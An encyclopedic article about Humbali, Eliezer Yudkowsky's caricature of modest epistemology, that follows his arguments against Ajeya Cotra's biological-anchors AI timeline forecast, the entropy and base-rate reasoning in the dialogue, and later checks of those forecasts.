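# Humbali: Yudkowsky's caricature of modest epistemology in the debate over AI timelines

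## The dialogue, the forecast it attacks and where Humbali comes from

Humbali is a fictional character invented by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to represent a way of reasoning about uncertainty that Yudkowsky thinks is wrong. He appears in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky's long dialogue about when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Yudkowsky thinks it will come sooner than the forecasters he is arguing with do. Humbali calls this arrogant and says a humbler person would start from somebody else's published estimate, become less certain, and move towards the opinions of credible people.

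Yudkowsky posted the dialogue on 1 December 2021 on LessWrong, a forum for writing about rationality and AI, in a series called the 2021 MIRI Conversations. His main target was a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was then a large funder of AI safety work and part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Humbali thinks he is defending Cotra's forecast.

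### Cotra's forecast

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI or something like it will arrive, usually given as a probability for each year. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated the arrival date of "transformative AI", which she defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To simplify the question, she assumed that a developer would get there by training a single very large model. She then asked how much computation the training would take with 2020 techniques, and in which year somebody could afford it.

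The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so she used it as her measuring stick. Her central estimate was that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. She allowed the AI ten times as many, to reflect how crude the designs of 2020 seemed. Training such a model costs vastly more than running it, and for most of her estimates Cotra calculated the cost with a formula:

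training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs to process one second's worth of human experience. P is its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. K and α describe how the need for training data grows as models get larger. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. That might be about a word for a model learning to write grammatical English, or years for one learning to run a company. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

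She did not settle on one answer. She used six "biological anchors", each a different reading of what it took to "train" the human brain, and gave each a weight according to how plausible she found it. These are the figures in Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, a summary of the report:

| Anchor | What fixes the amount of computation | Median (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
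| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, H from a second to about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, H up to about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, H up to about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

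The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. (The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), swaps the weights of the short and long horizons. Either way the three neural network anchors carry 65% between them.)

None of this was affordable in 2020. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so by Alexander's arithmetic a training run of 10³³ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra projected three trends that would make training more affordable. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach a billion dollars by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The probability by a given year is the share of her weighted distribution that the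 richest project could pay for by then.

The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The year at which a forecast reaches 50% is its median, and Yudkowsky gives Cotra's as 2050. The rounding is hers: Epoch AI explains that she chose a round number to avoid a show of precision, and Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, also gives "~2050" as her original figure. (It has aged badly. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls a timeline centered on the 2050s no longer plausible.)

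Yudkowsky takes more liberties with the report's standing. In the dialogue, a character named "OpenPhil" presents it as a Very Serious report which the organization's leadership takes Very Seriously. Cotra had marked it as a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. In the post that released it, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described her numbers as "very much in flux" and asked people not to pass the key charts around. But the draft came from the foundation with probably most of the money in the field, and Alexander thought it likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. An estimate like that could become what reasonable people are expected to believe, despite her caveats.

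### Modest epistemology and Pat Modesto

Yudkowsky had been arguing with people like Humbali for years. In *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he called their position "modest epistemology". His example is a footnote in which he had called Japan's monetary policy deranged. A friend asked how he could claim to know this, and Yudkowsky spells out the doubts that tend to follow: experienced economists run the Bank of Japan, trillions of dollars depend on their decisions, and an amateur who thinks he has spotted an obvious blunder is more likely to have misunderstood something.

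Yudkowsky uses the term "modest epistemology" for arguments that people should rarely trust their own reasoning over the opinions of others or over base rates, meaning how often something happens among similar cases. One of his examples is the head of an effective altruism organization, who recommends remembering that anyone has a 50% prior chance of being below average. Another is the software developer Hal Finney, who endorsed "abandoning personal judgment on most matters in favor of the majority view".

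Yudkowsky defers to others in some fields. He trusts the market over his own judgment on the short-term prices of large stocks, because thousands of well-paid people compete to find errors in those prices and get rich by correcting them. He sees less reason to trust the Bank of Japan, since nobody gets rich by correcting its mistakes and its governors earn no bonus when the economy grows. He therefore looks at the incentives in a field to decide how far to trust its experts, and sees no need to add a general self-doubt.

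The chapter is less clear about who holds the view Yudkowsky is attacking. The friend who questioned the footnote said that he rejects such arguments. An Oxford effective altruist, whom Yudkowsky credits with a crisp statement of the case for modesty, later said that Yudkowsky had misunderstood. Finney states the view himself, but Yudkowsky calls him an extreme case.

Yudkowsky gave the view a spokesman, Pat Modesto, in *Hero Licensing* (2017), a dialogue that supplements the book. It is set in 2010, when Pat, a stranger, finds Yudkowsky writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a piece of fan fiction. A masked visitor, clearly Yudkowsky from 2014, describes a future in which the story has more reviews than any of the 500,000 other Harry Potter stories on its site. The younger Yudkowsky puts the chance of success on that scale at about 10%, while Pat thinks 0.1% would be generous.

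Pat takes the "outside view", which means forecasting a case from the record of similar cases (its "reference class") and ignoring its particular details. Of the 500,000 stories, perhaps 5,000 are good enough to compete. Pat grants that Yudkowsky could reach the top tenth of those, which gives him one chance in 500, and then halves that to allow for better writers on other sites. Pat also asks what Yudkowsky has done to justify a higher figure, such as writing Harry Potter fiction before or consulting the leading authors. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license", meaning that Pat wants proof that he already has the status to attempt a plan that seems above his station.

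More broadly, Yudkowsky complains that such doubts are as easy to raise against people who are right as against people who are wrong, so they can't help anyone tell the two apart. He describes a trick in which a critic picks a reference class that predicts failure, then treats every argument that the case doesn't belong in that class as further evidence of overconfidence.

The argument has some force, but the example is rigged. Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when the story had already succeeded, so Pat was bound to look foolish. One success chosen afterwards is weak evidence that 10% was a good estimate in 2010. Testing the estimate would require looking at the other projects Yudkowsky gave a one-in-ten chance, including the ones nobody has heard of.

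### Where Humbali comes in

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* has five scenes, dated 1988, 1999, 2004, 2006 and 2020. In each, somebody predicts the future of AI, and in all but the 1999 scene the prediction rests on a comparison with the brain or with evolution. Yudkowsky objects to such comparisons because nobody knows how the computation an AGI needs relates to the computation biology used. Humbali appears in every scene except the one set in 2004.

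In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010, when he expects supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's computing power. The character "Eliezer", who has Yudkowsky's habits of thought from 2021 but no knowledge from after 1988, replies that timing a new technology is nearly impossible. He adds that he is confident one could build a mind using less computation than a brain. Humbali enters in response to the word "confidently" and asks how Eliezer can criticize Moravec for overconfidence and then be confident himself a moment later.

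Humbali introduces himself as Chris, Pat Modesto's cousin, and says Pat had to stay away because "Modesto" looks too much like "Moravec" on a screen. He claims to stand for good calibration (giving probabilities that match how often things turn out true), intellectual humility, the outside view and reference class forecasting. Eliezer answers that two of these are not like the other two, and that Humbali cannot use any of the four.

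Humbali spends most of the next exchange asking "what if you're wrong?" He suggests that a computer might only be intelligent if it simulated every neurotransmitter in the brain. Eliezer finds that absurd, though he allows that slower chemical changes inside neurons might matter more than Moravec assumed. Humbali considers the two possibilities equally plausible, since nobody can rule out either. He finally makes a specific request, which is that Eliezer, being so uncertain, should spread his forecast around Moravec's date of 2010.

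The 1999 scene is at Yudkowsky's own expense. A reader of an earlier draft thinks he ought to mention that, as a teenage futurist, he predicted superhuman AI for 2020 and a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Humbali sees a deep character flaw in the teenager and is appalled that he gave no probability distribution. Eliezer replies that almost nobody did in 1999, and that being plainly wrong at least let him notice his mistake, which a dignified, very wide distribution around the same bad guess might have hidden.

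In the 2004 exchange, the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects a $1,000 computer to match the brain by 2023. Yudkowsky asks him why computing would keep improving at its old pace once machines could do the research. The exchange is only a few lines long and really took place at a talk.

By 2006, "Somebody on the Internet" has estimated that the evolution of the brain took about 10⁴³ operations in total and concluded that AGI is far off. Humbali wants to use the figure as a base rate, and Eliezer tells him to shut up. This is the most telling of Humbali's early appearances, because he has learned something since 1988 but still reasons the same way. He admits that Moravec's number was the wrong one to anchor on, but he thinks the new number is better and that any error in it is equally likely to be in either direction. He concludes that he need only widen his range and keep 10⁴³ in the middle.

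The last scene is a long argument between Eliezer and OpenPhil over Cotra's report. Humbali returns near the end from a lunch break. He announces what his reaction will be before he has finished reading, and it is "what if you're wrong?" He stays for most of what remains, and by the end he has made three arguments:

- Someone unsure of their own model should center their forecast on the available base rate, which for Humbali means the latest biological estimate.
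- Someone who might be wrong should raise the entropy of their forecast, that is, spread the probability more evenly over the years, and this will move AGI further into the future.
- Someone who disagrees with credible people should move at least a little towards their view.

OpenPhil then asks whether Yudkowsky is claiming that it argues like Humbali. "Good heavens, no!" says Eliezer, and that is why Humbali is a separate character. He thought the point needed making because he had recently met an effective altruist who seemed puzzled and even offended that he wasn't shifting his opinions towards OpenPhil's to the extent that he was uncertain. OpenPhil protests that one person's remark is no evidence against an organization. Eliezer agrees, adding that people who defend MIRI by saying that even a tiny chance of disaster would justify its work don't speak for him either. He also says that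 OpenPhil has mostly kept to the substance of the question, which he calls a more dignified stance than his own.

The disclaimer separates the question of whether Cotra's forecast is any good from the question of whether Humbali is right about humility. The answer to one doesn't settle the other. The disclaimer is also weak evidence that anybody reasons like Humbali, because Yudkowsky reports only one conversation, without a name or a quotation, and it matches only Humbali's demand to defer. Yudkowsky fills in all of Humbali's answers, but he was more careful with the OpenPhil character. Where that character would explain how well its model fits the past, he leaves the answer blank and writes that he cannot predict what OpenPhil will say.

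## The argument from a biological base rate

Humbali's first argument starts from a calculation by Moravec, who worked out how much computation the retina performs, scaled that up to the whole brain and got 10¹³ operations a second. He expected the best supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010, and they reached it in 2008. Eliezer objects that nothing connects the speed of the machine to its intelligence.

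Humbali concedes that Moravec hasn't proved his date of 2010, but thinks Moravec has supplied a base rate. AGI would be unlikely, Humbali argues, if the top supercomputers could perform only ten million operations a second, and its absence would be odd if they could perform ten quintillion. Humbali concludes that anyone unsure of their own model should center their forecast on 2010, and that anyone who refuses must be very sure of some other method.

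That range runs from 10⁷ to 10¹⁹, and Moravec's 10¹³ is its midpoint in powers of ten. But a person could accept both ends and still have no reason to put the median at the midpoint. That requires also believing that the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

Eliezer also denies that the number is a base rate. An insurer gets a base rate for house fires by counting houses and fires. Here there is one species with general intelligence and no AGI to count, and he thinks engineers designing a mind have too little in common with evolution producing a brain for either to serve as a proxy for the other. The Moravec character makes a better case than Humbali does. He says only that his figure isn't "zero evidence", because evolution has no foresight and still produced intelligence using about 10¹³ operations a second, so people with the same computing power shouldn't find it too hard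 to do the same. Eliezer answers that, by this reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders.

In 2006 Humbali replaces Moravec's number with the estimate that evolution used 10⁴³ operations, and again expects any error to be equally likely in either direction. Eliezer disagrees because re-running evolution is what somebody would do with unlimited computers and no idea how to design a mind. People learn more about designing minds over time and seldom forget it, so a method that needed less computation was likely to turn up, even though nobody could say which. One could therefore have foreseen that the estimate was too high, and widening the range around the same center doesn't fix that.

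The OpenPhil character later challenges this reply, pointing out that Eliezer calls the biological estimates both worthless and predictably too high, when he shouldn't be able to tell which way a worthless estimate errs. Eliezer admits there is "some justice" in this and separates two claims. He holds that biological estimates give very little information about dates, and that his own view of AI, independent of those estimates, makes him think OpenPhil's dates are too late.

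### "What if you're wrong?"

Humbali also challenges Eliezer with a question. Eliezer is confident that a good enough designer could build a mind that uses less computation than a brain, for two reasons. First, a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel. A fast serial computer can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't generally true. Second, the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation, which suggests to him that evolution hasn't perfected the software either.

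Humbali suggests that a computer might have to simulate every neurotransmitter molecule. Eliezer takes more seriously the worry that Moravec overlooked long-term potentiation, the lasting change in the strength of connections between neurons, because biology often turns out to contain an extra, computationally demanding process that nobody had counted. The neurotransmitter theory would be right only if the brain were close to the most efficient general intelligence possible. Humbali gives the two worries equal weight, as if being possible were enough to make them equally probable.

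Eliezer advises people to keep looking for a model that makes narrower predictions. If they can't find one, they should put a probability distribution on their ignorance and remember that it describes only *their* ignorance, since somebody else may know more. He thinks "what if you're wrong?" is a useful question for people who have never considered it, but a flawed one for everyone else, because it sounds just as forceful after they have corrected their mistake as it did before.

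I think most readers would side with Eliezer about the molecules.

Yudkowsky's account of how he tells good worries from bad ones is weaker. When Humbali asks, he credits experience of being surprised by reality, which an opponent cannot check. Informed people also disputed one of his "obvious" points. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, one reader argued that cells copy DNA using close to the minimum energy that physics allows, so biology isn't as wasteful as Yudkowsky suggests. Another replied that this was about energy, while the question was how much computation intelligence needs.

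### Three unknowns and a 20-watt brain

Eliezer's main case against Moravec is that the date of AGI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available,
- how much people know about building minds,
- how much computing power it takes to build one at a given level of knowledge.

AGI becomes possible when the first quantity, available hardware, reaches the third, required hardware. Moravec had a good graph of the first, but nobody has a graph of the second, and the third is almost completely unknown. Available hardware rises and required hardware falls, so the two should cross eventually, but that doesn't tell us the year. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could date the disaster without knowing the minimum IQ today.

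The Moravec character says he might be off by a factor of a thousand, which is only ten years at the pace of Moore's law (the steady growth in computing power). His method would give a rough but useful date if that were the true uncertainty, but it would be almost useless if the uncertainty were a factor of 10²⁰. Eliezer thinks Moravec has no grounds for the smaller figure.

In the comments, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about forecasting AI, defended the use of computing power to model AI progress. He argued that progress comes from computation, human research and time, and that computation has grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI while the research workforce has grown by only a few. He concluded that computation deserves most of the modeling effort because it has changed the most. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether older methods could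 match newer ones if given more computing power.

Chess offers a partial test, and it supports both Shulman and Yudkowsky. The comments compare the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. Modern software would have won that tournament with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have made winning more than 1,000 times cheaper. By that measure, hardware seems to matter more. But software looks far more important for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs can't get there at any realistic scale. Shulman's approach works best while existing methods still improve with more computation, and Yudkowsky objects that nobody knows how long they will.

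Yudkowsky also argues that Moravec's reasoning would prove too much. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how either of them uses it.

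Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered on its behalf in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He said he would be interested in a forecast based on power consumption if the evidence for it resembled the evidence for one based on computation. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and start to succeed at vision and speech as its consumption came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. There would also have to be no better measure. He added that human engineers seem more likely to match the brain's use of computation than its use of energy.

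This is a good answer to the charge that any resource would do equally well, but it also makes the argument depend less on biology. On Karnofsky's account, computation is a better guide than watts largely because AI systems have been observed to improve with more of it, and one could study that relationship without mentioning brains.

### A bound or a best guess

Karnofsky's larger complaint was that Yudkowsky had attacked a claim Cotra didn't make. Her calculation concerns one expensive route to transformative AI, and she expected that by the time a developer could afford it, somebody might well have found a cheaper one. That makes her median something like a soft upper limit, but she treated it as a central estimate because other considerations, such as shortages of training data, suggested a later date.

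In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky drew on her work to put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He reasoned that by 2060 developers would be "swimming in compute" and would have had 40 years to solve any other problems. He said he could sympathize with estimates from 25% to 75% for 2060, but not with any above 50% for 2036.

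This defense doesn't support Humbali's argument, because it treats the biological estimate as an upper limit, while he wants to center the forecast on it. Karnofsky even told people who had short timelines based on other evidence that Cotra's report gave them no positive reason to change their minds.

Yudkowsky briefly addresses the upper limit in the dialogue. It holds only if the compute-intensive route would work, and he suspected it wouldn't. He guessed that if somebody scaled up the exact design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to the size of a brain, it would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4, which didn't yet exist. Karnofsky thought that something not too far from the GPT design would probably succeed with decades of further innovation. Neither side could settle this disagreement about AI by appealing to humility.

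### Moravec's record and Platt's law

The dialogue's subtitle calls biological forecasting "the trick that never works", a claim that depends on how badly the earlier forecasts did. A commenter pointed out that Moravec had expected affordable brain-level computers only in the 2020s. Yudkowsky suggested that this might be a revised argument from 1998, ten years after the original. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Yudkowsky had probably misread Moravec. In his 1988 book, Moravec predicted a $10 million supercomputer with the brain's power before 2010 and a $1,000 computer with the same power by 2030. Christiano took the forecast for AI itself to be somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins. Another commenter found a passage in the book where Moravec puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028.

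These passages count against a later revision, though forecasters still disagree about how to read them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group the AI Futures Project, says Moravec predicted 2010 in 1988 and 2040 in 1999. It still says forecasts based on the brain's computing power have "a surprisingly good track record". Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used the method in about 2000, and both predicted the late 2020s.

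Christiano also asked what Yudkowsky was comparing these forecasts with. Karnofsky pressed the same point, arguing that most people in 1988 would have said human-level AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about, and that even a forecast of 2010 to 2020 looks impressive by comparison. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that a critic can show a method to be bad without having a complete alternative. That is true, but "never works" is a claim about results, and a forecast that misses by 15 years can still be better than every available alternative.

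Yudkowsky's other historical evidence is Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050. Yudkowsky suspected that thirty years is what sounds reasonable, and that a model with enough adjustable numbers will produce that figure whatever the evidence.

Matthew Barnett, another commenter, plotted the law against past predictions and judged it "pretty much empirically validated", at least for a half-joking law. Karnofsky disagreed, saying a proper trend line would give a date more than thirty years out. Barnett then fitted one and found Karnofsky was right. When he left out all predictions later than 2100, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years away. But he called the cutoff arbitrary, and removing the most distant forecasts is bound to bring the median closer.

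The data therefore support a loose version of the law, in which people tend to say "a few decades". Karnofsky noticed that Yudkowsky was now arguing from a reference class, which is what he objects to in Humbali. The two uses differ somewhat, because one can at least count past AI forecasts, and Yudkowsky says that earlier failures justify only skepticism that a good argument could overcome. Karnofsky also replied that if AGI arrives when he or Yudkowsky expects, then "a few decades" was a fairly good answer for most of the time people were giving it.

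### How the forecasts have fared

By 2026 there was enough data to check Cotra's inputs. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander draws on a comparison by John Crox, who compared Epoch AI's measurements with the assumptions in a 2023 extension of Cotra's model by the researcher Tom Davidson. The key quantity is "effective compute", the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

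Cotra's forecast was close on spending and chip prices. Most of the error was in algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year, whereas the forecast had assumed a 30% annual improvement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three other estimates. In all three, the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, rather than every two to three years as Cotra had assumed.

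Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers in which the halving time was 16 months. She lengthened it because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but couldn't do so with transformative AI. That adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the shortfall in the growth rate (measured on a logarithmic scale). The rest came from the study itself, because progress on an easy, well-studied task turned out to be a poor guide to progress at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she'd spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

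With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's version gives AGI in about 2030 instead of 2043. The biological part hardly affects the result, and Alexander finds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast. Faster growth also makes mistakes about the target matter less. At 10.7-fold a year, being wrong by a factor of ten shifts the date by about one year. He can't tell whether Cotra's anchors were well chosen or lucky, and nobody will know how much computation AGI takes until somebody builds it.

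Yudkowsky had expected a new paradigm to overturn the calculation, and Alexander says no such shift has come. The largest change he finds is the arrival, around 2024, of models that use more computation while answering, and he doesn't think it is big enough to count. This is a fair response to the dialogue's talk of AI "eating" computation in unfamiliar ways. But Yudkowsky also wrote that a fairly small change within deep learning would be enough if it cut computing costs by more than half every two years. Costs did fall faster than that. He had also singled out Cotra's rate, the number that proved wrong, objecting that it implied an absurdly small 50-fold gain in efficiency since 2006.

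His guess about GPT looks worse, because models didn't stall near the level of GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on its index of AI abilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The speed-up roughly coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. He was talking about the exact GPT design and the training methods of 2021, which nobody has scaled up to the size of a brain. But his guess turned out to be a bad reason to doubt that deep learning would get much further.

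Forecasts have since moved to well before 2050. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project in November, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, from which they calculate that AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model less than three months earlier, a speedup that large had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

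Other forecasters give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. The survey's milestone also requires much more than AI that can do an AI researcher's job. A commercially available system must beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor, and most of the panel must agree that this has happened. This definition can't explain the whole gap, because the AI Futures Project's second milestone is also very broad. However, the survey predates METR's estimate.

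If the shorter forecasts are right, Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI well before 2050, and following Humbali's advice would have made his forecast worse. His reasons were less accurate than his date. Alexander credits him with arguing that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s. The first seems to be coming true, though Yudkowsky had thought it less likely. Cotra's account of how progress would happen was mostly sound, but her date was probably twenty years too late. Karnofsky's upper limit has held up better than his lower one, since in 2021 he couldn't sympathize with a chance above 50% by 2036, and that is now an ordinary opinion.

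The AI Futures Project no longer uses the biological numbers to estimate how much computation AGI needs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* instead extrapolates from the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, on the grounds that by 2025 this was better evidence than a comparison with the brain.

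## The argument that more doubt means later dates

Humbali's second argument would work just as well if nobody had ever measured a retina. In the last scene of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he asks whether Eliezer expects AGI sooner than OpenPhil does. Eliezer dislikes naming years, but admits that he behaves like someone whose median falls well before 2050. Humbali then reasons like this:

1. Someone who expects AGI sooner packs more probability, on average, into each year in which it might arrive.
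2. A forecast with more probability packed into each year has lower entropy.
3. Someone who might be wrong should move towards higher entropy.
4. Eliezer might be wrong, so he should move his median later, towards OpenPhil's.

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a list of possible outcomes with probabilities p, the formula is

H = −Σ p ln p

and the unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.33, and a coin that always lands heads has zero. Entropy is highest when every outcome is equally likely, which is why someone who knows nothing about a six-sided die should give each face one chance in six. Humbali wants to treat the years like the faces of a die.

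Humbali also argues that, to the extent that Eliezer might be wrong, the world will look more like OpenPhil's forecasts in general, including the prediction that the world economy will double over four years before it first doubles in one. This wouldn't follow even if the first three steps were right. OpenPhil's forecast has its own assumptions about brains, training and spending, so it isn't just a less certain version of Eliezer's, and a person who doubts one detailed forecast has no particular reason to believe another. Eliezer could raise the entropy of his forecast by putting more probability on next year and on the 23rd century, but OpenPhil thinks both unlikely, so this would move him further from OpenPhil's view.

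### A median 50,000 years away

Yudkowsky interrupts the dialogue at this point and asks readers to work out their own answer. He warns them to consider whether Humbali is right before they try to prove him wrong.

Yudkowsky answers with the counterexample of somebody whose median for AGI is 50,000 years from now. This person might reason that our species has existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so perhaps it will take about that long again. Eliezer asks whether this forecast would be very unconfident. Humbali says of course it would, as a matter of math, though he finds it a little too unconfident even for him. Eliezer points out that such a person is about 99% sure that AGI won't arrive in the next 1,000 years. Humbali admits that he would call somebody overconfident if they told him that.

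The numbers are easy to check with the simplest kind of forecast, an exponential waiting time, in which AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. If every year counts equally, this forecast's entropy is 1 + ln(median / ln 2).

| Median wait | Entropy (nats) | Chance of no AGI within 30 years | Chance of no AGI within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.67 | 12.5% | almost zero |
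| 30 years | 4.77 | 50% | almost zero |
| 50,000 years | 12.19 | 99.96% | 98.6% |

Humbali is right that the longer forecasts in this table have more entropy. But the person with the highest entropy is also nearly certain that AGI won't arrive in the lifetime of anyone now alive. Entropy here measures uncertainty about which year AGI will arrive, and a person can have no idea of the year while being very sure that it won't be soon.

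The first step of the argument isn't always true either. A forecaster could spread half of the probability evenly over the next ten years and the other half evenly over the following 500. The median would be ten years away, and the entropy would be 4.95 nats, higher than that of the forecast with a 30-year median. The forecast with the earlier median has less entropy only if the two forecasts have roughly the same shape.

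After giving up the 50,000-year forecast, Humbali now thinks a forecast spread over the next century, with its median 30 years away, is "about as uncertain as anybody could possibly be". Spreading it out further would mean declaring that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and narrowing it would mean declaring that it probably will, both of which seem overconfident to him.

This argument would work equally well for any other median. Everyone is 50% sure that AGI will arrive before their own median, so a person with a median of ten years, or of 300, could say that anybody who disagrees is too confident about that period. Humbali also isn't maximally uncertain about dates other than his median. If his forecast were the exponential one in the table, he would be 79% sure that AGI won't arrive within ten years and 90% sure that it will arrive within a hundred.

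Humbali has also stopped using the argument he started with. By his original rule, OpenPhil should move its median later than 2050 because it might be wrong too, and then later again because it might still be wrong. There is no reason under this rule to stop at 30 years. Humbali stops there because his own estimate was already there, and he says that rival views add extra assumptions to the "assumptions that seem natural and obvious to me".

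### Why "maximum entropy" needs a starting point

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who posts as davidad, worked out what goes wrong mathematically. For a continuous quantity such as a date, entropy exists only relative to a base measure, the weighting that counts as "even":

H = −∫ log(dp/dμ) dp

Here p is the forecast and μ is the base measure. The ratio dp/dμ compares the probability of a stretch of time under the forecast with its weight under the base measure. Without other constraints, entropy is highest when the forecast matches the base measure. Dalrymple therefore thinks a better name for maximizing entropy would be "the principle of minimum updating". It keeps the forecast as close as possible to the base measure, so it is a good guide to humility only if the base measure is sensible.

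His source is the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who explained in *Prior Probabilities* (1968) that people had been extending the entropy formula from lists of outcomes to continuous quantities by replacing the sum with an integral. The result changes when somebody describes the same quantity differently, for example by the logarithm of a time instead of the time itself. Jaynes derived the continuous version properly, as the limit of longer and longer lists, and found that it contains an extra function, called the base measure. Apart from a constant factor, this function is also the prior (the probabilities held before seeing any evidence) of somebody completely ignorant of the quantity. So nobody can use the formula to find the prior for complete ignorance, because they have to put that prior in first.

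Humbali gives every year equal weight. The most basic of Dalrymple's several objections is that the future has no last year, so the weights add up to infinity and can't be turned into probabilities. Any forecast can be spread out further, so none has the highest entropy. If the average waiting time is fixed in advance, the exponential forecast has the highest entropy, but then the date comes from whatever set the average, not from doubt.

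A cutoff would also make the total finite. Dalrymple considers an absurdly generous one, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ years, the largest number that a standard computer format can store. Equal weights would then put the median around 9 × 10³⁰⁷ years away. He thinks the deeper problem is that nothing justifies equal weights. They make sense for a shuffled deck because swapping the labels on two cards doesn't change what a person knows. But if somebody reversed the order of all future years, forecasters would notice that the problem had changed.

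Jaynes looked for changes to a problem that would make no difference. In one of his examples, two people want to estimate how often a random event happens, and their watches run at different speeds. If both are completely ignorant of the time scale, they are in the same position and should start from the same prior. The only prior that allows this has weight proportional to 1 divided by the rate. Applied to a waiting time, it spreads weight evenly along the logarithm of time, so the stretch from one to ten years gets as much weight as ten to a hundred, or a hundred to a thousand.

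If entropy is measured that way, all three forecasts in the table have exactly the same entropy, 1.58 nats. Changing the median from ten years to thirty, or to 50,000, shifts the forecast along the logarithmic scale without changing its shape. So with this measure, Humbali's claim that a shorter timeline means more confidence fails even for forecasts of the same kind.

A defender of Humbali could answer that nobody was arguing about infinite time. Suppose that at the start of 2021 someone was sure AGI would arrive by the end of 2100 and knew nothing else. If they gave every year equal probability, the median would fall at the end of 2060, not far from Cotra's. This is probably the most charitable reading of Humbali. But if they spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of the time until AGI, from one year to 80 years, the median would fall near the end of 2029. The two medians are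 three decades apart, even though they rest on the same information.

Neither answer is correct for AGI. Jaynes's rule is for people who have no idea of the time scale, and AI forecasters have some idea because they know how fast computers and algorithms have been improving. The logarithmic weights also add up to infinity unless somebody chooses a cutoff at each end, and a lower cutoff of one month instead of one year would bring the median even closer to the present. The 50,000-year forecast likewise depends on the starting date. Somebody who counted from 1956, when AI research got its name, instead of from the origin of our species, would have said in 2021 that AGI was probably about 65 years away.

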